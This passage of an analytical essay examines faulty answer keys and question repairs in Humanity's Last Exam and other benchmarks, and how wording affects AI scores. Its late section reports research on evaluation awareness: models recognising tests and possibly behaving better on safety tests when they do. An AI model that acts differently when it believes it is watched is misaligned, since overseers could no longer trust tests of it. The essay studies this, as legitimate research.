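Some of the later corrections came from the public. From February to 21 March 2025, the organisers ran a bug bounty that rewarded people for reporting errors. Only major errors affecting a question or its answer qualified. The first person to report an error had priority, and the organisers alone decided what counted. They checked every report themselves and sometimes asked the question's author. Anyone who posted a question or an error publicly lost any claim to a reward, presumably because AI developers might collect the post as training data.

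A reward programme like this depends on who takes part. A mistake in a popular area of mathematics has a fair chance of attracting someone who can spot it in an evening, but perhaps only a few dozen people could spot one about hummingbird anatomy, and one of them would have to hear about the programme within a few weeks and care enough to look. FutureHouse published its audit more than three months after the organisers had finalised the questions, so many disputed chemistry and biology answer keys had probably passed the checks by both students and the public.

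The organisers also removed easily searchable questions, which they found by giving search tools to models from OpenAI and Perplexity. This made the exam a better test of what AI systems know without the web, but did little to make the answer keys more accurate. If a model with search reaches the recorded answer, that is some evidence that the answer is right, so the removed questions were mostly sound. Removing them may have slightly raised the share of faulty questions among the rest.

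According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, models scored about the same after these changes. That isn't surprising, and it doesn't show that the removed questions were sound. A system that scored 8% on 2,700 questions had 216 right. If it had been marked wrong on all of the 200 questions that went, its score would have risen only to 8.6%. (The replacements from the reserve would make the change harder still to see.)

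The organisers planned HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating with corrections and new questions. They wanted researchers to be able to switch to it once AI systems reached the "noise ceiling" of the original exam, the point where faulty questions prevent scores from rising much further. On a changing test, scores from March and October may be based on different questions, so people who report scores have to say which version they used. In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions.

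### What wrong keys do to scores near the top

When the exam came out, its faulty questions hardly affected anyone's conclusions. The best system, o1, scored about 8%. Even if every disputed answer key had been wrong and o1 had answered all those questions correctly, its true score would have been below 25%. Wrong keys couldn't explain the systems' overconfidence either. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%, so it often gave high confidence to answers that really were wrong.

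Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5 reached 25% in August 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and the best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard is now about 55%. On HLE-Diamond, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 80.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 71.3%. Much of the difference between 55% and 80% could come from using different questions and systems, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answer keys the organisers removed.

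*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of human markers who sometimes make mistakes, and it works for faulty answer keys as well:

$$r = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of questions that a system really gets right, $r$ is the score it receives, $s$ is the chance that a right answer is marked right, and $\alpha$ is the chance that a wrong answer is marked right. Suppose 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and systems never match a wrong key. Then $s$ is 0.846 and $\alpha$ is zero. A perfect system would score 84.6%, and a system that scored 55% would really have 65% of the questions right.

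The gap between two systems shrinks as well, because it is multiplied by $s-\alpha$. If one system really has 90% right and another has 80%, they score 76% and 68%, so the gap shrinks only from 10 points to 8 and the better system still comes first. Wrong keys have a much larger effect on what we can infer from a wrong answer. They can account for at most 15 of the 92 points lost by a system that scores 8%, but they could account for 15 of the 20 lost by a system that scores 80%. A researcher who studied the second system's "mistakes" to find out what it can't do might spend most of her time on questions that it had answered correctly.

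The formula assumes that faulty questions affect every system equally, which they may not. If the organisers' estimate is right, about 385 of the 2,500 questions have a disputed answer key. If two systems did equally well on the sound questions, but one matched the recorded answer on 30% of the disputed ones and the other on 17%, the first would lead by 50 questions, or two percentage points. The first system might more often interpret ambiguous questions as the writer did, or give the writer's answer where experts disagree. It might also have had access to the answer keys, which have been public, along with the questions, since 2025.

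This also means that a system could score above the ceiling. If one scored 95% on the original exam, either far fewer than 15% of the keys would have to be wrong, or the system would have to be giving wrong answers that match wrong keys. For the same reason, Live Science's figure of around 90% for human experts in their own fields is a little hard to reconcile with the organisers' estimate, though they could both be correct within the audits' margin of error.

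The usual confidence intervals don't account for wrong answer keys. In August 2025 the organisers' leaderboard gave GPT-5 a score of 25.3% with a margin of 1.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% with a margin of 1.6. GPT-5 ranked higher because the bottom of its interval was just above the top of Gemini's. Those margins are about what the number of questions alone would produce if every key were right. Adding questions would narrow the intervals, but if the new questions had wrong keys at the same rate, the error from wrong keys would stay the same size.

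On HLE-Diamond, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 80 questions out of 1,000. Wrong answer keys could produce a lead that large only if there were many of them and they consistently favoured Fable, which seems unlikely in a refined set. Astra leads Gemini 4 Neon by nine questions, so the two systems would be level if nine keys were wrong on questions that Gemini answered correctly and Astra didn't.

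## How AI systems' answers change when a question is repaired

AI systems usually score higher on a faulty question after an expert has repaired it. They may be giving better answers, the repair may have created a different question, or the marker may now accept an answer they were already giving.

### Three kinds of repair

The botanist could repair her lily question in three ways:

1. She asks for a whole number, so that a system no longer has to choose between "6x" and "72 chromosomes". This makes the form clearer and leaves the task alone, but the system may answer differently.
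2. She states which plant is the mother. "Nine sets" used to be a fair answer, and now it is wrong. This adds an assumption, so the scores before and after belong to two different questions.
3. She notices that she typed 27 instead of 72, and corrects the key. The systems never see the key, so their answers can change only by chance. The marking changes.

Many repairs do more than one of these at once. A tester can still isolate the effect of the key by keeping the old answers and marking them again. If $S(w,k)$ is a system's score with wording $w$ and key $k$, and $w'$ and $k'$ are the repaired versions, then

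$$S(w',k')-S(w,k)=\underbrace{S(w,k')-S(w,k)}_{\text{marking}}+\underbrace{S(w',k')-S(w,k')}_{\text{answers}}$$

Repairing a question can change a system's score because the marking changes or because the system's answers change. Testers can measure the effect of the marking by re-marking the original answers. A change in the answers may come from the question's clearer form or from the assumptions added to it, and testers can separate these effects by also trying a version in which only the form is tidied. Most published comparisons report only the total change in score.

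### How Alibaba's researchers repaired Humanity's Last Exam

HLE-Verified is a repaired version of the exam's full public set of 2,500 questions. Zhai and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, went through the set in two stages.

The first stage was a search for questions that were usable without changes. Outside specialists judged each question's wording, answer key and rationale separately. Several AI systems tried each question eight times, and a language model compared their answers with the key. After reviewing all of this, in-house experts accepted 668 questions in which they found nothing wrong with the wording or the key.

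In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, first to the wording, then to the solution, then to the answer. AI systems also proposed repairs. The in-house experts chose one version or combined several, but each question still had to test what its author intended. This produced 1,143 revised questions, and the other 689 went into the "uncertain" group. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a question about heraldry could be uncertain only because the team had no reliable way to settle it.

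The team sorted the faults into 19 classes:

| Part of the question | Classes of fault |
|---|---|
| Wording (5) | Ambiguous or contradictory; wrong facts; missing information; ruled out by accepted theory; notation that distorts the meaning |
| Rationale (10) | Redundant steps; circular reasoning; conflict with known facts; steps that contradict each other; a rule used outside its scope; unjustified certainty; a missing condition; plausible reasoning with a hidden flaw; solution paths that disagree; faulty notation |
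| Answer key (4) | Wrong; incomplete; too vague to check; faulty notation or units |

The most common faults differed by subject, more for the wording than for the keys. Each percentage below is a share of the faults found in that part, not a share of all questions:

| Subject | Most common fault in the wording | Share of key faults that were plain wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Notation (40.0%) | 89.4% |
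| Physics | Ambiguity or contradiction (57.1%) | 80.0% |
| Chemistry | Notation (56.5%) | 71.4% |
| Biology and medicine | Wrong facts (33.3%) | 97.2% |
| Computer science | Notation (94.6%) | 78.1% |

One of the repaired computer science questions is about speculative decoding, a way of making a language model run faster. A draft model proposes the next word, and a target model accepts it with probability

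$$r=\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

where the two $P$s are the probabilities that the models assign to that word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The contributor's key was "less than 1", because a graphics chip uses different routines for the two jobs and they produce slightly different numbers. The team changed the key to exactly 1, since in theory the two probabilities are equal.

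The old answer key was wrong if the question was about the algorithm, but it may have been right if the contributor was asking what an engineer would see on real hardware. In that case, a better repair would have been to specify real hardware in the question. An AI system that knows the formula will answer 1, so the repair may have turned a question about practical experience into an easier one about a formula.

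### What happened to the scores

Zhai and colleagues ran AI systems on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, five times per question. The "repaired questions" in this table are those whose wording or key the team changed:

| System | Score on all questions (%) | Score on repaired questions (%) | Calibration error on repaired questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
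| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 → 29.0 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

According to the paper's abstract, the systems' scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the questions with faulty wording or answer keys. The overall ranking of the systems hardly changed.

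Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points on the whole set and by 29 to 42 on the repaired questions, mostly because scores rose. A system that is 90% sure of a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, and well calibrated once someone corrects the key. The systems' confidence changed much less. On questions with faulty wording, it was only 2 to 11 points lower before the repair than after.

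We can use the table to estimate how many questions really changed. If a system's score on the untouched questions stayed the same, the repaired share of the test is its overall gain divided by its gain on the repaired questions. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95/38.04, or 26%, and the figure is the same for four of the other six systems. On 2,500 questions, 26% is about 650, so roughly 500 of the 1,143 revisions probably changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. The fact that 668 questions were accepted without changes therefore doesn't mean the other 1,832 were wrong.

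Even 26% is well above the exam organisers' estimate of 15.4%. Some of the difference must come from small repairs to notation that an auditor might have let pass. The HLE-Verified procedure also does not let a question's author reply to an objection.

The same arithmetic turns up something odd, which is that most of the systems did better on the repaired questions than on the rest. After the repairs, Grok scored 43% on the repaired questions but only about 24% on the others. For GPT-5.2 the figures are 52% and about 40%, and only for Gemini are they nearly equal. There are at least three possible explanations:

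- The difficulty screening let through easy questions with wrong keys. Once someone corrects the key, such a question is an easy one in a hard exam.
- The untouched questions include the uncertain group, some of which still have wrong keys.
- AI answers helped the team to find faults and settle repairs, so the new keys may lean towards answers that AI systems tend to give.

The last of these is the most serious for anyone using HLE-Verified to measure AI systems. Zhai and colleagues treated AI answers as a signal and left the decisions to experts. But an expert who has just seen several systems give the answer 48 may find it hard to keep a contributor's answer of 72. The team could have measured this effect by having experts repair a sample of questions without seeing any AI answers.

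The researchers' employer also develops two of the eight systems they say they tested. There is no sign that this helped its models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points overall, a smaller gain than four of the other six systems in the table had, and the second Qwen model is missing from the table. Several gains given in the paper's text differ from the table by a few tenths of a point or more. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking also have identical scores before the repairs on both sets, which might be a copying slip. None of these problems is large enough to erase a gain of 30 points.

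### When only the marking changes

A few studies come close to isolating the effect of marking. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-marked three models' existing answers to 96 tax-law calculations after fixing the marking program, which had mishandled decimals and zeros. Each model's number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 to between 87 and 91. The answers and the keys had not changed, so the low scores had been almost useless as a measure of the models.

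Correcting the answer keys can have nearly as strong an effect. In word sense disambiguation, a system decides which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that after experts corrected 211 labels in a standard test, GPT-5.5 was newly marked right on 190 of those items and newly marked wrong on 5. The corrected labels did not exist when OpenAI trained the model, so it can't have memorised them. But models had helped choose which labels people checked, which made such gains more likely.

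Correcting an answer key can also lower a score. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of scanned documents that programs have to sort by type. On the 1,166 test pages with a changed label, one of the two best programs still gave the old, wrong label 76% of the time and the new one 16%, because it had learned from training pages with the same kinds of error. The two best programs lost a little accuracy when the auditors corrected the labels, but every program gained accuracy when the auditors dropped the doubtful pages instead.

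If a system's score rises after the answer key is corrected, that is decent evidence that the system had been working out the answers, while a drop suggests that it had learned the test's mistakes. Removing faulty questions can't distinguish these two cases, and it raises nearly every system's score.

### Repairs in physics and scientific programming

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, including the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 questions, and it was marked wrong every time on 98 of them. Physics PhD students blamed the question or its answer key in 86 of those cases, the marker in 4 and the model in 8.

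GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after an audit in which Ansari and colleagues dropped 86 of the 202 questions instead of repairing them. The model got about 95 of 202 right before the audit and about 91 of 116 afterwards. The whole rise comes from the smaller number of questions, so the evidence that the dropped questions were faulty is the audit's verdicts on them rather than the new score.

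How good are those verdicts? If they are all right, 43% of the exam's text-only physics questions are faulty, nearly three times the organisers' estimate for the whole exam. The students had an AI-generated review in front of them, and the contributors had no chance to reply. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, and in 13 of those cases one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement. The true share could easily be a good deal lower than 43%, but some of the faults are beyond argument. One question asks for the ratio

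$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}$$

where the $\theta$s are angles between stars. The recorded answer is $-\sqrt{2}$. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, and a reviewer could have seen that in seconds without knowing any relativity. The right answer is $2-\sqrt{2}$.

For two other benchmarks, the physicists repaired faulty questions where they could. In CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, they found faults in 30 of 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% with the same marker. One of the repairs shows why the gain is hard to interpret. The question asks which of four statements about a quantum model of magnetism are correct. The original key was a and c, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered a and b. The expert specified a one-dimensional chain, limited one statement to a special case and changed the quantity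 in another. The key became a, b and c, which matched GPT-5.6 Sol's new answer. Because the question, the key and the answer all changed, we can't say that GPT-5.6 Sol had been right the first time.

CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, comes closest to separating the terms. Its official answer keys are secret, so the auditors worked out their own for 56 of its 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% with the original wording and the auditors' keys and marker. The auditors then repaired the wording of 19 problems and dropped two, and the score rose to 87.5%. Repairing a third of the problems added surprisingly little, between two and six points depending on how the model had done on the two dropped problems.

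In one of the 19, the expert had to state whether a formula used Pauli matrices or spin operators. Physicists use both, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. Presumably the model had often used the intended convention before the expert stated it.

Artificial Analysis had reported only 32% for the same model on all 70 problems. The auditors left out 14 of those problems, but that could account for only part of the gap between 32% and 83%. They hadn't yet reworded any questions, so most of the gap must come from the answer keys, the marking and the way the test was run.

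The results are different in scientific programming. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) corrected 262 defects in SciCode, a benchmark in which a system writes working code for research problems, and ran twelve models on both versions. Scores on the individual steps rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was a convention that the answer key required but the question didn't specify. In one problem, for example, a system could either flip the signs in the last column of a matrix or leave them unchanged. Both choices are standard, but the key accepted only one. Wrong answer keys were the next most common defect, with 33 cases.

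The twelve models took the same test twice with only the benchmark's data changed, so this is better evidence than a comparison between different sets of questions. Most of the scores come from single runs, though, so some individual differences will be luck. Hu and colleagues also found that models don't always follow a convention stated in the question. One problem gave an unusual version of an equation, and without extra background text, three strong models used the textbook version instead without saying so.

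### Rewording, notation and pictures

The studies of pure rewording mostly start from clear questions and test whether a different phrasing leads the system to wrong answers. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two small models scored 6 to 10 points lower on reworded school science questions. Larger models and models that reason before answering are less affected by rewording. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B answered 81% of one test's questions correctly in their original wording, but scored 53% on a strict measure that requires correct answers across rewordings. With its reasoning mode on, it scored 98% and 91%. GPT-4.1 scored 94% and 85%.

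A strict score exaggerates the effect of wording, because a system will also sometimes get a question wrong when it is asked the identical question several times. A system that is right 97% of the time has only an 86% chance of answering correctly five times in a row. The same study found that when GPT-4.1 had answered the original question correctly, it got a reworded version wrong just 4% of the time.

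The best-known evidence on notation comes from the instructions for the exam's reviewers, in which Phan and colleagues remarked that models often get a question right once someone adds or improves the LaTeX, the markup that scientists use to typeset formulas, and that turning an image into text often helps too. They gave no figures. This gave contributors an awkward incentive to leave their formulas messy, since tidying them could get a question rejected in the screening.

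Experiments that changed only the notation have found smaller effects. *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025) gave small models the same physics questions in LaTeX and in plain text, and the difference was negligible. One model reasoned correctly throughout on 38% of the LaTeX versions and 39% of the plain ones. A single question in *TokSuite* (2025), about cubic metres, goes against the reviewers' experience. All 14 small models tested answered it correctly when it was written in plain text, but only eight did when it was written in LaTeX.

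These results may not conflict, because the experiments compare two correct notations, while the reviewers were probably repairing broken ones. If a web form turns $x^2$ into "x2", the system has to infer what the writer meant, and fixing the formula restores the missing information.

The advice about images has firmer support. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were less accurate when the text of a question arrived as a picture. When *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words with images, accuracy fell by 13.5 points for one image and around 20 for more. Adding blank white images to the full text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. Models that reason before answering lost less. According to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), models lose accuracy partly because they write much shorter answers to a picture of text and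 skip the step-by-step work. Writers can't always follow the advice, though, because words often can't adequately describe an image such as a botanist's photograph of a flower.

Rewording a question can also introduce new flaws. When language models rewrote the questions in TruthfulQA to remove writing flaws, the share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. But *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

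### Missing assumptions and false premises

An AI system answering a benchmark question can't get missing information by asking for it, and the marker for Humanity's Last Exam gives no credit for a response without a definite answer. One physics question that Ansari and colleagues audited, from the PRISM-Physics benchmark, asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The options are 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the time couldn't be determined from the information given. This was the best answer, but it got no credit because the keyed answer was 33.

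More often, systems don't point out any problem with the question. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models do well on solvable questions but are bad at declining to answer questions that give too little information. Sometimes a model's reasoning identifies that information is missing, but the model gives a definite answer anyway.

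A related fault is a false premise, where the writer has assumed something untrue. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 questions about quantum computing with false premises, such as the claim that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems, and 350 ordinary open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 Pro got 65% of the false-premise questions right and 81% of the others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66% and 80%. All nine models in the comparison did worse on the false-premise questions, but the premises may not account for the whole gap because the two sets contain different questions.

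Small models can do much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' devices and found that it made up an answer to 69% of 110 false-premise questions.

Telling a system to check a question's premises can make it dispute more of them without making it much better at telling true premises from false. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a small Llama model never explicitly disputed a false premise under an ordinary prompt. When told to check premises, it disputed 74% of the false ones, but also 57% of the sound ones. Adding a similar warning to every question in a benchmark could therefore lose more right answers than it gains, at least with small models.

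Background added to a question can also mislead a model, even when it is true. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models questions with a true note about the wrong year, place or person. For example, a question about California's minimum wage in 2015 might come with a note about the wage in 2016. On questions the models had answered correctly without a note, these irrelevant notes led them to the wrong answer 29% of the time, and false notes did so 75% of the time. The irrelevant notes did almost no harm when a note with the correct fact was also included. An expert who adds background to a question should therefore make sure it covers exactly the case the question asks about.

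### How much of a low score each fault explains

After the repairs in HLE-Verified, the systems recovered between 11% and 15% of the points they had lost on the exam. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, had lost about 60 points and recovered 8. Most of the remaining losses were the systems' own errors, though some may be due to wrong answer keys in the uncertain group.

Nobody has measured how many of those recovered points came from fixing form, assumptions or answer keys, but wrong keys probably account for more than half. Among the questions in mathematics (the exam's largest subject) and biology that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at first, experts found the wording valid in over 92% and the key wrong in 37% to 38%.

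Missing assumptions matter more when a subject has several standard conventions and the marking is strict, as in SciCode. In CritPt the effect was only a few points, because a strong system often infers what the writer meant. Newcomers' omissions may have a larger effect when the convention in their own small field differs from the textbook one, as in the lily example.

Clumsy form alone probably lowers the strongest systems' scores on text questions by a few points at most, but it can lower small models' scores by ten points or more. Images are still a handicap for many systems.

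All these shares grow as systems improve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 98 physics questions on every attempt, and the physicists attributed only eight of those failures to the model. The model still failed about a fifth of its single attempts at the sound questions.

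## Whether newcomers' questions show how AI systems treat ordinary users

AI systems usually score higher on a question after it has been repaired, but people who use chatbots at home or at work have no reviewer to repair their questions. A newcomer who doesn't know a test's conventions may ask questions much as an ordinary user does, so her unpolished drafts might show how AI systems behave in daily life, which polished test questions would hide.

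For this to be right, four things have to be true:

1. Newcomers word their questions differently from experienced question writers.
2. The difference is still there after review.
3. AI systems answer differently because of it.
4. Newcomers' questions resemble those of ordinary users.

There is decent evidence that experts break a benchmark's conventions when nobody has taught them the rules, and that AI systems' answers depend on how people ask. The evidence is much weaker that published questions still break those conventions after reviewers have cleaned them up, or that experts ask questions the way members of the public do.

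### What experts ask when they have no conventions to follow

In 2023 an opera expert asked two chatbots, "Was Maria Callas American?" Callas came from a family of Greek immigrants in New York and later took Greek citizenship. ChatGPT answered no and YouChat, a web search chatbot, answered yes. Both mentioned her Greek citizenship. On a five-point accuracy scale, the expert gave ChatGPT one point and YouChat two. A reviewer for Humanity's Last Exam would have asked whether the question was about birth or citizenship. If the question had gone into a benchmark with "yes" as the correct answer, the marker would have given full credit to YouChat's answer, which the expert thought poor.

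For *Credible Without Credit* (2023), Peskoff and Stewart asked ten experts they knew for five common and five niche questions each. One expert asked, "Which was the first novel?" The experts rated the answers to niche questions only 0.16 points less accurate than the answers to common ones. The study was small and each expert had their own idea of accuracy, but it gives no sign that the chatbots' weaknesses showed mainly on niche questions.

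*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did something similar on a much larger scale, with 524 people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding paid research participants. All had formal education in their field and at least three years' work experience in it. The researchers asked each person for five questions they had come across at work or were curious about, and 92% of them later judged answers to at least one of their own questions. The final set has 2,177 questions in 32 fields. One asks which exercises to use in a singing class with a teenager who has puberphonia (a voice that stays high after puberty).

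The experts labelled 444 of the questions, or 20%, as having a single unambiguous answer. Roughly four in five would have broken the most basic convention of Humanity's Last Exam, that each question has one such answer. But the researchers' instructions influenced this mix. They asked for questions that no single web page could fully answer, and they required at least two of each expert's five to describe a hypothetical scenario. In the final set 39% do, close to the required minimum of 40%. Malaviya and colleagues had no access to records of real queries, so they call the collection a simulation of how experts look for information.

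The answers came from Bing Chat and several set-ups of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date. Experts found nearly nine in ten of GPT-4's own answers useful, but across all the systems they rated just over half of the individual claims "definitely correct". The answers that weren't useful were often hedged or vague responses to unusual questions. A closed-ended test would have recorded these answers only as wrong.

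Few later projects asked experts for questions in their own words. *ResearchQA* (2025) describes several of the later projects. KIWI took its questions from the related-work sections of papers, and ScholarQABench had researchers write them from scratch, but both stayed small because researchers are hard to recruit. SciArena collects queries from volunteers. ResearchQA itself extracts questions from survey articles in 75 fields, which made it larger but removed any trace of how a person would phrase a request. *Xpertbench* (2026) replaces exam questions with professional tasks and grades the results against criteria. *DeepFact* (2026) criticises this line of work, including ExpertQA, for relying on agreement between experts, which can't reveal blind spots the experts share.

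*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of experts writing such questions. The researchers used Mixtral, a small open model, to build a system that answers questions about scientific papers, and had scientists question it about their own papers. Two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions. Ten others at NASA's Langley Research Center wrote 120, then talked through the answers in two-hour sessions.

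One of the ten wrote deliberately misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with them. Another made part of a question easy and part very hard, and described this as "swinging for the fences". A third got an unexpected answer and had second thoughts about the question: "Maybe in part because of the way I asked it." In such cases the scientists considered whether the system's reading might have been fair, a doubt a reviewer would have raised before anyone ran the test.

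The scientists also left out things that were obvious to them. One question on the research team's list, "What are the most influential sources?", meant the earlier work that the paper's author had relied on most, but the system wrote about sources in other disciplines. Eight of the ten outside scientists noticed that the system had misread at least one question. Only nine of the 188 questions simply asked the system to confirm a fact.

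This study contains a rough comparison between people who knew the rules and people who didn't. The system was supposed to answer only from the papers. The two scientists on the team kept to questions that the papers could answer, but the ten outsiders sometimes asked for more. The model was instructed to indicate when information was missing, but it tried to answer these questions from its general training, and the scientists found the results too broad. As the claim predicts, a question that broke a convention exposed a fault that the other questions had not. However, this is a single observation about an old, small model, and the two groups asked about different papers.

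The outsiders also knew they were testing a machine, and their instructions invited them to write "probing questions". Most people who ask a chatbot about a paper want to know what is in it and have no reason to try to trick the chatbot.

### What review and screening remove

Anyone who wants to learn about ordinary users from a published benchmark has to consider how review changed its questions. A reviewer's job is largely to remove the features that make a newcomer's draft look like a user's question. For example, a helpful chatbot might have replied to the botanist's first draft about lilies that the answer depends on which plant is the mother, and given both answers, but the version the organisers accepted would not have prompted that reply.

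A benchmark based on real users' queries may not keep their wording. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes medical and legal tests in which users' queries determined the topics, but experts wrote the questions.

Screening for difficulty makes the questions even less like ordinary use, because people don't choose what to ask a chatbot based on whether it will fail. A high failure rate on the remaining questions is therefore very weak evidence of how often these systems fail the public.

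The instructions in Humanity's Last Exam would also have made it obvious that even a perfectly casual question was part of a test, because they ask the chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, which hardly any user does.

Some of the experts' omissions remain after review, such as the unstated conventions in SciCode. But these are an unrepresentative sample, since they are the ones reviewers also missed, often because the reviewers were used to the same conventions. Members of the public leave out quite different things.

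### Do AI systems respond to the way people ask?

A study of medical triage comes closest to separating the effect of wording from other factors. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The earlier study's cases were written in the first person but were much tidier than a real patient's message. They gave exact durations, and half included measurements such as laboratory results. The chatbot had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and could not ask questions.

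In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the same 60 cases as a patient might, without adding or removing facts. A physician found that eight rewrites had changed the content or its urgency, so the researchers replaced them. Six leading models then answered both versions of the cases, sometimes with a letter and sometimes in prose. Two language models converted the prose answers into letters.

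| Wording | Form of the answer | Advice within the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

The patient's wording changed overall accuracy by only two or three points, raising it when the models gave a letter and lowering it when they wrote prose. The last column varies much more, but it covers only four cases. In the bottom row, every rating that was too low was a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The replies typically told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high, but the models that converted the replies had to reduce this advice to one letter.

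Multiple-choice questions can also understate a model's performance. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct letter in none of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

About 60% of the prose answers to the patient-style messages made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A closed-ended test can't record this behaviour. The models gave conditional advice just as often when the researchers kept the original wording and removed only the test instructions, such as the one to answer with a letter. The instructions were therefore the main reason the behaviour had been hidden, and a test builder could reveal it without newcomers by letting the systems answer experienced writers' questions freely.

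Effects that are small on average can still be large for individual users. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models changed their triage advice when the patient's text varied in clinically unimportant ways.

### Can AI systems tell a test from an ordinary request?

If a system behaves differently when tested, its answers to a newcomer's questions could mislead us about ordinary use, even if the newcomer imitates a user well. Signs of this had appeared by early 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often identified their exact purpose.

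Researchers also look for signs that a model recognises a test by recording its internal activity as it reads prompts. They then fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that test recognition improved with model size in a fairly regular way.

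Does casual wording prevent this? Test prompts tend to be longer and more structured than ordinary ones, as *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) points out, so a probe might be detecting little more than layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) addresses this by comparing four kinds of prompt:

| | Layout of a benchmark | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| From a test | Questions from MMLU and similar sets | Items from a test of dialogue |
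| From real use | Users' messages, rewritten as test questions | Users' messages |

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that probes give limited evidence that a model recognizes an evaluation once one controls for the prompt's structure. It used a language model to rewrite benchmark questions as text resembling a Slack message or an email. The rewriting model had to add realistic names and cut phrases such as "Identify the error", but leave all the data and equations unchanged. As the title suggests, larger models rely less on the prompt's format and more on its context.

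So casual wording may disguise a test from a small model, but it probably works less well on a large one. Chatbots seldom get questions about the first endosperm nucleus of a lily cross, and a casual opening wouldn't make such a question look much more ordinary.

It's less clear that recognizing a test matters for questions like this. A probe can show that a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from ordinary requests without showing that its answers differ. The usual worry is that a model might behave better on safety tests because it recognizes them, but it is harder to see why it would give a different chromosome count.

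### What happened when the public asked

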